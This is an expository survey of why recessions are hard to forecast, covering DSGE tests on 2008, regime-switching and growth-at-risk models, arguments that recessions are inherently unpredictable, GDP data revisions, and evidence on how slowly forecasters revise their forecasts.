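In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) tested whether a model with a financial sector would have done better in 2008. They compared three versions of the Smets–Wouters model, using the data available at the time. The first had no financial frictions. The second added financial frictions based on the theory of Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist, along with data on a credit spread (the interest rate on medium-quality corporate bonds minus the rate on ten-year government bonds). The third also used the spread and the Fed's interest rate for the quarter that had just ended, which are known immediately, unlike GDP.

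In October 2007, private forecasters expected output to grow by at least 0.5% a quarter, or about 2% at an annual rate. All three models forecast slower growth. The basic one put growth in early 2008 barely above zero, and the two with frictions put it slightly lower. Del Negro and Schorfheide write that these two models put the probability of a fall in output at 50% or more in each quarter. A blog post by Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide puts it at only "above 25 percent" for the version with the latest spreads. By either figure, the models gave a better warning than the Blue Chip average of private forecasts.

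None of the models or private forecasters came close to predicting the fall in output in the fourth quarter of 2008, which was about 1.7% according to the May 2011 figures. In July 2008, the models with frictions had forecast roughly zero growth for that quarter, and the actual fall was just outside their 90% probability range. The basic model and the private forecasters had forecast weak growth in 2008 and a rebound in 2009.

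The largest difference came on January 10, 2009, when all three models were estimating growth for the quarter that had just ended. The basic model still estimated growth of 0.5%. The model with frictions and spreads through September estimated zero growth, because Lehman had failed only two weeks before the end of that month. With the October to December spreads added, its estimate was about the same as that of the private forecasters, who had three months of news to draw on.

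This shows that current financial data can help a model detect a crash several weeks before the first GDP figures. But by then the quarter was over and the recession was a year old. Even the one-variable example would have forecast a further decline at that point if the fourth quarter's figure had been available. A 1.7% fall is about 6.6% at an annual rate, which gives a forecast of −0.7% for the next quarter.

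Del Negro and Schorfheide also used the model to explain the recession afterwards, with data through early 2011. They attribute the fall in output mainly to two kinds of shock that represent trouble in financial markets. Economists can use a model to explain almost any recession this way, as a series of bad shocks. But when they forecast with it, they set all future shocks to zero, so a good explanation afterwards is no evidence that the model could have predicted the recession.

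The test also involves some hindsight, because the economists knew in 2012 that credit spreads had mattered in 2008. *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2014) partly answers this objection by using a model with financial frictions that had been available before the crisis. The model predicted a sharp contraction, but only once financial stress had jumped in the fourth quarter of 2008, according to an earlier draft by the same three economists. Edge and Gürkaynak wrote in 2010 that the real test of the next generation of models would be the first business cycle after their creation. The next American recession was caused by a virus, so it was a poor test of a theory about credit.

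### Models that switch between two regimes

Another possible remedy is to drop the assumption of a single normal level. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton proposed a model in which the economy is always in one of two regimes, roughly expansion and recession. Each regime has its own average growth rate, and each quarter the economy has a fixed chance of switching to the other. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model estimates the probability of each one from the growth figures.

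Suppose that in a switching model, growth averages 3% in an expansion and −2% in a recession, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points around each. An expansion has a 95% chance of continuing for another quarter, and a recession has a 75% chance. If the economy is known to be in a recession, the forecast for next quarter is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 3, or about −0.8%. The single-regime example above forecasts growth of about 0.9% after a quarter at −2%. So a switching model can forecast that a recession will continue, which ordinary VARs rarely do.

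The model is much less useful before a recession starts. However long the expansion has lasted, the model gives a 5% chance of a recession next quarter and forecasts growth of about 2.8%. Even after a recession begins, it takes time to distinguish it from an ordinary bad quarter. If output shrinks at an annual rate of 2% for three quarters in a row, the estimated probability of being in a recession is 28% after the first quarter, 71% after the second and 90% after the third. The corresponding forecasts for the following quarter are 1.8%, 0.3% and −0.4%, so the model first forecasts a fall in output after nine months of recession.

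*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports that the simplest version, Hamilton's original model, failed to identify periods of low output in actual US data. A version in which the size of the shocks can also change did better, because growth is more erratic when it is low. Its recession probabilities roughly matched the actual recessions, with some false alarms and misses.

Other recent work tries to relax the assumption that all recessions are alike. The model in *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (2025) combines many series into one measure of activity, then estimates the probability of a recession while letting recessions differ in depth and length. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (2026) presents methods for finding regimes directly in detailed data instead of in a national total. Both could help economists recognize a recession sooner, but estimating the current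 regime better is not the same as forecasting the next one. Ho's summary of the evidence from before the pandemic also reports that non-linear models in general had shown no systematic advantage over linear ones.

A switching model can warn of a recession only if its chance of recession changes with conditions. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* describes such a model, in which financial and economic indicators alter the odds of moving from a regime of high, steady growth to one of low, erratic growth. The paper's title comes from a different approach, which estimates the risk of a bad outcome directly, without regimes.

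### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk is the growth rate that the economy has a 5% chance of falling below. If it is −3% for the coming year, there is a 5% chance that growth will be worse than −3%. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016) estimates it using only current GDP growth and the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which combines 105 measures of stress in markets and banks and goes back to 1973.

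They use quantile regression. An ordinary regression finds the line that best predicts average growth. A quantile regression for the 5th percentile finds a line with about 5% of the outcomes below it, by counting a point below the line 19 times as heavily as a point equally far above it. Repeating this for the 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles gives four points of the distribution. The three economists then fit a smooth curve that can lean to either side and have thick tails through these points to get a complete density forecast.

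They found that worse financial conditions sharply lowered the bottom of the distribution but left the top almost unchanged. Current GDP growth helped to predict the middle but was little help with the extremes. The result is lopsided because average growth falls and uncertainty rises at the same time. Suppose financial stress lowers the point forecast in the earlier example from 2.5% to 0.5% and raises the standard deviation from 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points.

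| | Calm markets | Stressed markets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of growth below | −1.6% | −5.6% |
| Point forecast | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% chance of growth above | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Chance that output falls | 16% | 45% |

The lower average and the greater uncertainty cancel out at the top of the forecast distribution, but at the bottom they combine to reduce growth-at-risk by four points. The point forecast is still for growth, although the chance of a fall is now 45%. Linear DSGE models cannot produce this pattern, even with financial frictions, and Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone conclude that economists may need to solve such models without the linear approximation.

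To check that they were not just describing the past, they repeated the exercise for 1993 to the end of 2015, using only earlier quarters to make each forecast. The results were almost identical to those from the full data, although the financial crisis was not yet in the data used to forecast 2008. Adding financial conditions to GDP growth often made the density forecast more accurate and rarely made it less so. According to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2018), the method would have produced well-calibrated forecasts over the previous two decades. But the test used revised data, because a real-time record of the financial index existed only for recent years.

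### Does growth-at-risk give a warning?

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) make the most thorough criticism in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, which covers the United States and 12 other advanced economies. They noticed that the financial index moves closely with ordinary measures of economic activity. When the index deteriorates, factories and shops are usually already doing badly, so it may contain little new information about the future.

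They therefore split the American data into a general factor, common to financial and other series, and a financial factor, which captured only the remaining variation in the financial series. They made density forecasts for 1984 to 2019 with the same quantile method, using three sets of predictors: GDP growth alone, GDP growth with the general factor, and GDP growth with both factors. If markets provide an early warning, the set with the financial factor should forecast best.

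It had no noticeable advantage one quarter ahead and a very small one four quarters ahead. None of the three versions gave a useful signal before recessions. One quarter before output fell in early 2008, all of them gave the fall a low probability. The forecasts became much more uncertain only after credit spreads jumped in the fourth quarter of 2008. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also ran a test from 2005 on, using the data as first published and adding each series on the date it typically became available. Financial data improved these nowcasts only marginally.

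They also doubt that anyone can estimate the lower tail of the growth distribution well. In their results, they could estimate only average growth with any precision. This is plausible because there are so few bad quarters. The period from 1973 to 2015 has 172 quarters, so only eight or nine are in the worst 5%, and these come from a few recessions with different causes.

Both groups find that growth is weaker and less certain when financial conditions are bad, but they disagree about how much the financial index adds to a forecast. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone tested whether it improves on GDP growth alone. The other group tested whether it improves on a broad set of monthly economic data, which is a harder test and more relevant to a forecaster who has such data. On this evidence, growth-at-risk is a good way to describe a danger that other data already show, but there is little sign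 that it reveals the danger earlier. In early 2020, financial data did indicate the direction of the economy sooner, but no version came close to predicting the size of the fall.

*Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) distinguishes between whether financial indicators contain information about the risk of a severe downturn and whether they make forecasts more accurate. This distinction may explain part of the dispute. An indicator can contain some information and still make forecasts worse if its effect is so hard to estimate that it adds more noise than it removes. The paper proposes a way to test the two separately and applies it to the G7 economies.

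### Repairs since 2025

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), one of whom helped invent growth-at-risk, prove in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* that the original method's two steps contradict each other. The quantile regressions imply that the distribution's tail always has the same thickness, while the curve-fitting step lets the thickness vary with financial conditions. If the thickness is constant, the average loss in a disaster is always roughly the same multiple of growth-at-risk, so estimating it separately adds almost no information. Their new method lets the thickness depend on conditions. In a test on a long period of US history, growth fell within the predicted ranges about as often as it should have, and more reliably than with the old method.

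The original measure also tends to understate the danger when financial and economic conditions are already under stress, according to earlier research cited in *Heterogeneous economic growth vulnerability across Euro Area countries under stressed scenarios* (2025). That study instead estimates growth-at-risk for each country assuming that conditions have become extreme. This gives a more cautious figure, but someone still has to judge how likely the extreme conditions are.

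Another weakness is that a probability doesn't explain what might cause a recession, which a policymaker will want to know on learning that the risk has doubled. Amburgey and McCracken (2023), in *Growth-at-Risk is Investment-at-Risk*, partly address this by tracing the risk to business and housing investment. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues go further and combine density forecasts with the scenarios that central banks already draw up, which describe what might happen and why but have no probabilities attached. They choose the scenario weights that best reproduce the density forecast, and treat those weights as probabilities.

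With this method, different density forecasts implied very different weights for the Fed's scenarios of December 2007. The staff's seven alternatives included a credit crunch, but the scenarios as a group still covered the risk of a severe recession poorly. The method worked better for December 2018, when the economy was calm.

The Fed's staff had by then begun to add density forecasts to the Tealbook, basing them on financial and economic conditions. In April 2019 they added one that looked two years ahead, because the one-year version could show balanced risks even when they saw more danger further out. They suspended the two-year version during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they judged its results unreliable.

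## Are recessions unpredictable in principle?

The model of the one-variable economy in the previous section was exactly true, yet it missed nearly every fall in output. If the real economy is like that, better models won't help much. Several economists have defended forecasters on roughly these grounds, though they disagree about what makes recessions unpredictable. The defence is strong if no information available beforehand would have been enough to predict a recession, but much weaker if forecasters overlooked or misinterpreted information that would have been.

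### Unforeseeable shocks

Many recessions seem to start with an event that few people expected, such as a war, a bank failure or a jump in oil prices. Forecasters seem to rarely name such events in advance. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026), who runs an advisory firm, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the IMF. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets. But markets often move without a recession. Mouynes also complains that many outlooks list vague themes instead of making forecasts, so some of the failures may be due to vague writing.

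An and two colleagues tested a narrower version of the idea, that forecasters miss recessions because of crises. If so, forecasts should be better for recessions that didn't follow a crisis. The economists excluded all recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, and forecasts for the rest went wrong in almost the same way.

So currency and debt crises don't explain the poor record. The result is weaker evidence about unforeseeable shocks in general, because other such shocks may have caused the remaining recessions. The test also doesn't exclude recessions that followed only a banking crisis. The list of crises dates from 2008, so it can't include the euro area's debt crisis, although more than half of the recessions are from 2008 or later.

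Forecasts made after the shock provide a more direct check. Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September 2008, and 40 of the countries in the study had a recession in 2009. Of all the recessions from 2008 on, the consensus had forecast only ten by October of the year before, so it must have missed at least 30 of those 40 in October 2008. By then forecasters no longer had to foresee the shock, but they still mostly failed to work out its consequences.

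The claim that recessions come from unforeseeable shocks is also true almost by definition, because a shock in a model is whatever the model doesn't explain. *Where modern macroeconomics went wrong* (Stiglitz, 2018) argues that the shock of 2008 came from inside the economy, where markets had created a housing bubble that then burst. A model that included house prices and mortgage debt might have treated the crash as a consequence of the boom. Even so, a forecaster who recognized the bubble in 2006 could perhaps have seen that the risk of a recession was high without being able to say which year it would come.

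### Is there any signal in the data?

Ormerod and Mounfield (2000) argue in *Random Matrix Theory and the Failure of Macro-economic Forecasts* that growth figures are so close to random noise that no theory or statistical technique could improve forecasts much.

They took annual growth in 17 rich countries, mostly from 1871 to 1994, and set each year's figure beside those of the 12 years before it, which gave a table with 13 columns for each country. They then calculated 13 numbers, called eigenvalues, from the correlations between the columns. Eigenvalues show how much of the variation follows a common pattern, and here they always add up to 13. If growth were pure noise and the series were infinitely long, each would equal 1, but in a short series they spread out by chance. In 5,000 simulations with random numbers, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.33 to 2.01.

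In 15 of the 17 countries, all the eigenvalues were within that range. The exceptions were the United States and Britain, whose largest eigenvalues were only about 2.2. For comparison, Ormerod and Mounfield ran the same test on the yearly number of sunspots, which scientists can forecast well, and the largest eigenvalue was 5.4.

This is good evidence that a country's past growth is of little use in predicting its future growth. It doesn't support the wider claim, because the test used no other data. The test would miss any clear warning in interest rates, credit or house prices, and it could also miss a pattern that appears only in rare bad years. Ormerod and Mounfield found more signal in quarterly US figures since 1947, where the largest eigenvalue was 3.3, compared with at most 2.5 for random numbers.

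Edge and Gürkaynak's DSGE model, which used seven data series, forecast poorly. This fits the view that there is little information that would help predict the economy, at least in calm periods and in the series economists usually use.

### When the average shifts

A model can also fail because the economy changes after economists have estimated it. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish this problem from ordinary bad luck. They describe three kinds of unpredictability:

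- *Intrinsic* unpredictability is ordinary chance with known odds, as in rolling dice.
- *Instance* unpredictability means that the odds include rare, enormous outcomes, often called black swans. People may know how likely such an outcome is, but not when it will come or how large it will be.
- *Extrinsic* unpredictability means that the odds themselves change without warning. VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, which explains the theory for a wider audience, gives the example of someone replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time.

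Hendry and Mizon consider a sudden shift in a series' average the most damaging change of this last kind. At first it can look like a black swan, a rare extreme result, but black swans seldom come in a row. For any distribution with finite variance, the chance of a result at least ten standard deviations from the average is at most 1%, and the chance of two in succession, if they are independent, is at most 1 in 10,000. After a shift in the average, results that used to be extreme become normal. British unemployment, for instance, was much higher between the world wars than before 1914, and then low until 1979.

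The one-variable model shows how such a shift affects forecasts. Its average growth rate is 2.5%, and 35% of any deviation from that average carries over to the next quarter. Suppose growth is 2.5% just before the true average suddenly drops to −1.5%, nobody notices the drop, and there are no other shocks.

| Quarter after the shift | Actual growth | Forecast made one quarter earlier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
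| 1 | −0.1% | 2.5% | −2.6 |
| 2 | −1.0% | 1.6% | −2.6 |
| 3 | −1.3% | 1.3% | −2.6 |
| 4 | −1.4% | 1.2% | −2.6 |

Output shrinks every quarter, yet the model keeps forecasting growth. The forecasts fall as bad figures arrive, but the model still predicts each time that 65% of the gap between current growth and the old average will close. The old average is four points too high, so each forecast is 2.6 points too high (65% of four). Forecasts for a year ahead are off by almost four points. Before the shift, the model's errors were as often positive as negative.

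Re-estimating the model doesn't help much. If economists added these four quarters to 100 quarters of earlier data, the estimated average would fall only from 2.5% to about 2.4%.

Hendry and Mizon instead recommend forecasting from recent changes rather than from a fixed average. In the example, the forecast becomes this quarter's growth plus 35% of the change since the previous quarter. This forecast also misses the first quarter by 2.6 points but is exactly right after that.

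In practice the repaired model would do much worse, because it treats every random shock as a possible shift. With the shocks from the original example, which have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, its typical error is always about 3.5 points. The ordinary model's typical error is 2.5 points in normal times and about 3.6 after average growth drops by four points. The repair therefore makes forecasts much worse in normal times and barely improves them after the shift.

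The repair works better for series with larger shifts relative to their noise. Hendry and Mizon tried it on Japan's monthly exports from July 2008 to June 2011, a period that includes the collapse in exports during the financial crisis. An ordinary model's forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low while they recovered. The repaired model's typical error was about a fifth smaller, although its forecasts overshot at the turning points.

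They think the problem is worse for DSGE models. Households and firms in these models usually plan as though they knew the true odds of future events. After an unexpected shift, real people can't know the new odds, so the model's equations go wrong just when policymakers most need them. The VoxEU column compares this to a fire station that burns down whenever a fire breaks out. The Bank of England adopted a DSGE model in 2004 that, according to Hendry and Muellbauer's *The future of macroeconomics* (2017), clearly failed during and after the financial crisis. Long and Variable's *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon* objects that the criticism applies to models with fixed parameters, and that economists also have models without them. The switching models in the previous section are one example, although they too mostly detect a change after it has happened.

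Shifts can still be foreseeable, as Hendry and Mizon say. A shift has causes, such as a new law or a financial innovation, and someone who knew the cause in time could forecast the shift. But it is hard to get that information early enough. Oil prices, for example, help to explain past inflation, but they are at least as hard to forecast as inflation.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

If economists could forecast recessions, a central bank that believed a forecast would cut interest rates. If the cut worked, the recession would not happen, and the forecast would count as a false alarm. The only recessions that occurred would be ones nobody had forecast.

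In early 2008, the economist Scott Sumner was working on a paper arguing that economists would never again be able to forecast a recession. He recalls in The Money Illusion's *Do We Want Civil Engineers to Predict Bridge Failures?* that he assumed the Federal Reserve always set policy so that the forecast matched its goals. The Fed presumably never aims for a recession, so forecasters should never predict one. But by late 2008, they expected very weak growth in total spending for 2009, and the Fed had not done enough to change that. This discredited the idea, and Sumner concluded that the Fed was no longer following the rule he had assumed.

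He still defends a weaker version. In an Econlib column, he writes that forecasters look for patterns in public data, which policymakers who want to prevent recessions can also see. In another, he argues that the Fed would usually have prevented a recession if it could have predicted it, but he doubts that anything could have prevented a brief one in March 2020. He also limits the strict argument to recessions that start with a fall in spending, since lower interest rates can't reopen a closed factory or replace missing oil.

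The argument works better for mild recessions than for deep ones. Suppose a central bank can add at most two points to next year's growth. If it sees a fall of 1% coming, it can turn that into growth of 1%, and the forecast will have been wrong. If it sees a fall of 6% coming, it can only reduce the fall to 4%, which is still a deep recession, as expected. Forecasters should therefore get deep recessions right. But output fell by 5% or more in 33 of the recessions that An and colleagues list, and the consensus forecast missed at least 28 of them in April of the year before.

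The euro area offers another test, because its members can't cut their own interest rates. A forecast of recession in just one of them is therefore less likely to prompt action that prevents it. An and colleagues list 20 recession years in euro countries between 2010 and 2014, and here too the consensus had predicted at most five of them by the previous April. The test isn't perfect, because the European Central Bank could have acted for the whole area and governments could have spent more. Still, if successful forecasts were missing elsewhere mainly because policymakers prevented the predicted recessions, they should have been much more common in the euro area.

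The best evidence for the argument would be a set of recessions that policymakers had prevented. Researchers would need cases in which forecasters predicted that output would fall if interest rates stayed the same, policymakers then cut rates, and the economy kept growing. Ordinary forecasts are rarely suitable because they usually include the rate cuts the forecaster expects. Researchers would also have to show that the cut prevented a recession, since the forecast may have been wrong.

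Edge and Gürkaynak's point that successful policy can make a good model forecast badly also applies to warning signals. Suppose a rise in some interest rate always means that growth will fall by two points unless the central bank acts, and the bank always offsets the fall completely. Growth would then be the same with or without the signal, and a statistician would conclude that the signal was worthless. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, asks whether economists can judge an indicator's usefulness for policy by how well it forecasts, and in this example they can't.

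A forecast can also help cause the recession it predicts, because households and firms that believe it may spend less, as Hodgson points out in *Why Are Recessions So Hard To Forecast?* This would make some recession forecasts come true that would otherwise have failed. Whether this effect outweighs that of policy probably depends on how quickly the central bank acts and how many people pay attention to forecasts.

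### Is forecasting a fair test?

Some economists accept that their forecasts are poor but deny that this discredits their models. Reis (2017), in *Is Something Really Wrong with Macroeconomics?*, compares economists with doctors. If a patient asks whether they will be alive in two years, the doctor can only give the odds for someone of that age. Nobody thinks medicine has failed if the patient dies of a heart attack a year later. The purpose of medicine is to explain diseases, find treatments and show how a patient's choices change the odds.

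These are conditional forecasts, which give the likely result of a particular event or action. An unconditional forecast has to predict the event as well. Edge and Gürkaynak use the same distinction to defend DSGE models. Reis thinks economists did fairly well in 2008 by the standard of conditional forecasts, because they explained what was happening within days or weeks of Lehman's failure and central banks used their ideas to prevent a second Great Depression.

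Reis also argues that experts in other sciences look better only because people ask them easier questions. Meteorologists forecast the next few days well, but it isn't clear that they could forecast average rainfall over the next one to five years any better than economists forecast growth. Reis guesses that doctors would do almost as badly as economists at predicting next year's percentage change in deaths among stroke patients. He gives no data for either comparison. He adds that in 2015 the main American public funder of economic research spent $98 million on social and economic sciences, while the country's institute for allergies and infectious diseases received $4.2 billion. This funding gap may be a reason to expect less of economists, but it doesn't show that more money would make recessions predictable.

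Even if economists can only estimate the probability of a recession, critics can check those estimates against how often recessions follow, although this requires data from many years or many countries.

Stiglitz would judge models mainly by how well they explain and predict deep downturns. Some supporters of DSGE models say that economists never meant them for a once-in-a-century disaster. Stiglitz compares these supporters to a doctor who tells a seriously ill patient, "I only deal with colds". He argues that a deep recession can ruin lives, while it matters little to most people whether the economy grows by 3.1% or 3.2% next year.

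His more damaging criticism is that the models also failed at conditional forecasting, which means predicting what would follow if a given event occurred. They failed to predict the crisis of 2008, and their main assumptions ruled out a crisis of that kind. Policymakers who reasoned along these lines believed that even heavy losses on risky American mortgages would do little harm to the wider economy, because banks had spread the risk among many investors. That forecast proved badly wrong when the losses occurred.

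Stiglitz traces the mistake to the assumption that spreading a risk always makes it smaller. When one bank's failure can bring down others, links between banks can also spread the damage. He compares this to 100 Ebola patients arriving in New York. Nobody would send two to each state, because that could spread the disease.

This criticism seems right about the models that central banks relied on before 2008, which largely left out finance. It applies less to the field as a whole, since Stiglitz himself cites work from the 1980s and 1990s on how credit makes recessions worse. Reis replies to such critics that research has moved on. In the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, the share of articles combining macroeconomics and finance more than doubled after the crisis. But that doesn't show whether the new models are better. Like Edge and Gürkaynak, the economist Noah Smith argues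 on his blog, Noahpinion (2017), that the new models still had to be proven on new events.

The British economist Jonathan Portes, writing in Not the Treasury View (2020), partly agrees with both sides. He thinks critics were right to blame economists for failing to understand the causes of the 2008 crisis, but not for failing to forecast it. A year before he wrote, most of the more than 85 economists in the *Financial Times*'s annual survey had predicted little or no improvement in British growth in 2020. Their forecasts bore no resemblance to what happened, but because the cause was a pandemic, hardly anyone blamed them.

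## Do late data, incentives or habits of mind hold forecasters back?

Forecasters may also miss recessions because their data arrive late and are then revised, because a false alarm can lose them clients or credibility, and because people are often slow to give up a view. An and two colleagues list all three as possible causes but don't try to settle which matters most. Other research gives some idea of how much each could explain.

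### Late and changing data

BEA (2026) published its first estimate of GDP for April to June 2026 on July 30, a month after the quarter ended. If output had begun to fall in early April, the GDP figures would not have shown it for almost four months.

The first estimate of output can also be badly wrong. On January 30, 2009, BEA estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the fourth quarter of 2008. It revised the figure to 6.2% four weeks later and to 8.9% in July 2011. By December 2025 it was 8.5%, according to FRED. Not annualized, the estimated fall in that quarter has grown from 1.0% to 2.2%.

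Part of the first revision came from inventories, the goods that firms hold in stock. BEA's earliest estimate has only two months of data for some items, and the agency fills in the third month with assumptions. BEA first estimated that inventories rose by $6.2 billion, but they fell by $19.9 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Calculated Risk's *GDP Revision* (2009). BEA explains that such errors are a particular risk in recessions because some firms close and others stop answering surveys.

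The other quarters of 2008 also look worse now than they did at the time. The first column of figures comes from BEA's *Table 1.1.1. Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2009), and all figures are annual rates.

| Quarter of 2008 | Growth as published on January 30, 2009 | Growth as of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9% | −1.7% |
| Second | 2.8% | 2.4% |
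| Third | −0.5% | −2.1% |
| Fourth | −3.8% | −8.5% |

By the January 2009 figures, output had shrunk by 0.2% over these four quarters. By the current figures, it had shrunk by 2.6%.

A forecaster who misjudges the current state of the economy will also misjudge its path. Suppose that in early 2009 someone expected output to stay at its fourth-quarter 2008 level throughout 2009. With the January figures, this gives a growth forecast of −0.6% for 2009. With today's figures, it gives −1.8%, because output starts the year further below its 2008 average. The early data alone cause an error of 1.2 percentage points.

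In the one-variable model from earlier sections, growth of −3.8% leads to a forecast of 0.3% for the next quarter, while growth of −8.5% leads to one of −1.4%. But the forecasts for a year ahead are almost identical.

Forecasters in early 2009 had other information, however. Before BEA's first report, they expected it to show a 6.0% fall in GDP, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. 4Q GDP Revised Down To Show Sharpest Drop Since 1980* (2009). Their forecast was closer to the truth than the official figure. A month later, they expected BEA to revise its estimate only to −5.4%. The official data may have made them less accurate for a while, but it hardly kept them from seeing the recession.

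BEA's early estimates have the right sign 95% of the time, according to its *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023). But output fell in only 13 of the 108 quarters from 1996 to 2022, by current figures. A 5% error rate would mean about five quarters with the wrong sign, and if most of them were quarters of falling output, BEA would at first have missed a large share of the falls. The early estimates have improved, with the average revision in the first few months more than halving since 2010–14 (BEA, 2026).

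Late data can explain why forecasters take months to recognize a recession, but not much of their failure to predict one a year ahead, because even perfect, instant statistics would not yet show a fall in output.

### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that forecasters revise their forecasts too slowly. A simple test is whether one revision helps predict the next. It shouldn't if forecasters use all available information, because then only news can change their forecasts, and nobody knows in advance whether the news will be good or bad. A forecaster who cuts next year's growth forecast from 3% to 2%, and already suspects that another cut will follow, should have gone below 2% straight away.

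The consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 slid from about 3% in January 2008 to −3% by the end of 2009, and the forecast for Argentina in 2001 slid from about 4% towards −4%. Either reluctance to face facts or a run of fresh bad news could produce this pattern, so a fair test also has to include years that turned out well.

An and colleagues ran the test on all 1,306 yearly observations in their data. They compared the revision between October of the previous year and April with the revision between April and the following October. The coefficient was 0.35 for the consensus and 0.21 for the IMF, both far too large to be due to chance. A coefficient of 0.35 means that a one-point cut in the first period was followed on average by another cut of about 0.35 points in the second.

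The consensus coefficient was higher in emerging economies (0.38) than in advanced ones (0.29), perhaps because data there arrive later and are less reliable. The IMF's forecasts for advanced economies nearly passed the test, with a coefficient of 0.09.

Forecasters do revise slowly, but this explains little of their failure to predict recessions a year ahead. Between April and October of the year before a recession, the average consensus forecast fell by about one point. If the 0.35 estimate also applied to this earlier period, forecasters should have immediately cut by roughly another 0.4 points, or 0.6 if each further cut implied a smaller one after it. But their October forecasts were still 4.8 points too high.

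It matters more once the recession year has begun. Forecasts fell by an average of 2.8 points over the winter, and the same rule implies a further cut of one point, about half the error that remained in April.

### Does slow revision disappear in recessions?

An and colleagues also estimated the pattern separately for recession years. The consensus coefficient was 0.09 in recessions and 0.35 in other years, and the IMF's was 0.02 and 0.13. Neither recession figure is distinguishable from zero, and An and colleagues conclude that forecasters do not revise slowly in recessions.

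The evidence for this is weak. The published p-value for the consensus implies that the true coefficient in recessions could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, forecasters would be almost as slow to revise in recessions as in other years, so although the test didn't detect slow revision, it can't rule it out.

The method may also understate how slowly forecasters adjust. The equation includes a separate term for recession years, which lowers the predicted summer revision by about 1.6 points regardless of the winter revision. Forecasters cut their forecasts over the winter in nearly all of the 153 recessions, and over the summer in 129. If they regularly cut too little in the winter and caught up later, that term would capture much of the catching up, and the coefficient would not.

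Using forecasts for 78 countries from 1989 to 2008, Loungani and Tamirisa did find that forecasters revised slowly in most kinds of recession. For recessions in advanced economies, they found this even between revisions a year apart. They dated recessions differently and included more poor countries, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

### Old news and noisy news

Economists have two explanations for slow revision in which nobody is being stubborn.

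In the sticky-information model, which Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed in 2002, people update their forecasts only occasionally because keeping up with the economy takes effort. When they do update, they use all available information. Suppose half of all forecasters update each quarter, and news arrives that lowers the correct forecast from 3% to −1%. Each forecaster makes a single cut, but because they make it at different times, the average forecast falls gradually, to 1% in the first quarter, 0% in the second and −0.5% in the third.

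In the noisy-information model, all forecasters update all the time, but each gets a partly wrong signal about the economy and sensibly gives it only some weight. If that weight is one half, the average forecast again goes from 3% to 1%, 0% and −0.5%. Averaging cancels out the errors in the individual signals, but the average forecast still adjusts slowly because every forecaster gives new signals only partial weight.

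Both models lead to the same equation:

actual outcome − average forecast = [λ / (1 − λ)] × latest revision + unpredictable error

In the sticky-information model, λ is the share of forecasters who did not update. In the noisy-information model, it is the weight forecasters give to their old forecast. In the example, λ is 0.5, so the multiplier is 1 and the average forecast is still two points too high after the first cut of two points.

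*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) estimated this multiplier at 1.23 for US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, which makes λ about 0.55. Forecasters behaved as if they updated every six or seven months, or as if they gave new information slightly less than half the weight. Pooled forecasts of several variables, including output and unemployment, implied updates every four to five months, or a weight of 60–70% on new information. Data from 12 rich countries gave similar results.

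The noisy-information model seems closer to the truth for professional forecasters. They are unlikely to ignore the news for half a year when forecasting is their job, and the consensus forecasts change every month. The sticky-information model also implies the same λ for every variable, but Coibion and Gorodnichenko found clear differences. Forecasters were slower to update their forecasts of variables that are harder to measure and whose movements fade quickly, as one would expect if noise is the problem.

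How quickly forecasters reacted also changed with events. Their speed rose during the turbulent 1970s, peaked around 1983–84 and then declined as the economy became calmer, so they may have been unusually slow to react by 2008. In the typical US recession, they were as slow as usual at first, and their slowness became undetectable only one to two years after the recession began. Some recessions end sooner than that, such as the 2001 recession, which lasted eight months.

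When news is unmistakable, forecasters can react at once. In August 2001 they expected US output in early 2002 to be about 2% higher than a year before, but in a special survey after the September 11 attacks they expected it to be 0.5% lower. By February 2002 they had raised their growth forecasts substantially, so they may have overreacted to the attacks. Giacomini, Skreta and Turen (2022) found that their model of how forecasters update their predictions fits better in years without a crisis, which suggests that forecasters don't follow one fixed rule.

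Correcting forecasts for slow revision would not have helped much in the financial crisis. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite Christopher Crowe's estimate that this would have reduced the consensus forecasts' mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. That makes the typical error about 2.5% smaller.

The original inflation result is also in dispute. Frydman and Tabor split the same kind of data by period in a 2025 working paper, which is summarized in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* The multiplier was 1.12 in the 1970s but 0.07 from 1980 to 2019, which is indistinguishable from zero. They argue that forecasters were rational but faced changes in the economy that nobody could foresee, a view close to Hendry and Mizon's. Their study covers only US inflation, so it doesn't overturn the evidence that forecasters were slow to revise growth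 forecasts for 63 countries.

### Are forecasters stubborn?

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual US forecasters typically revised their forecasts too much, and only the consensus was revised too little. The result for individuals contradicts Nordhaus's psychological explanation, that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly", which implies that each forecaster's revisions should be too small.

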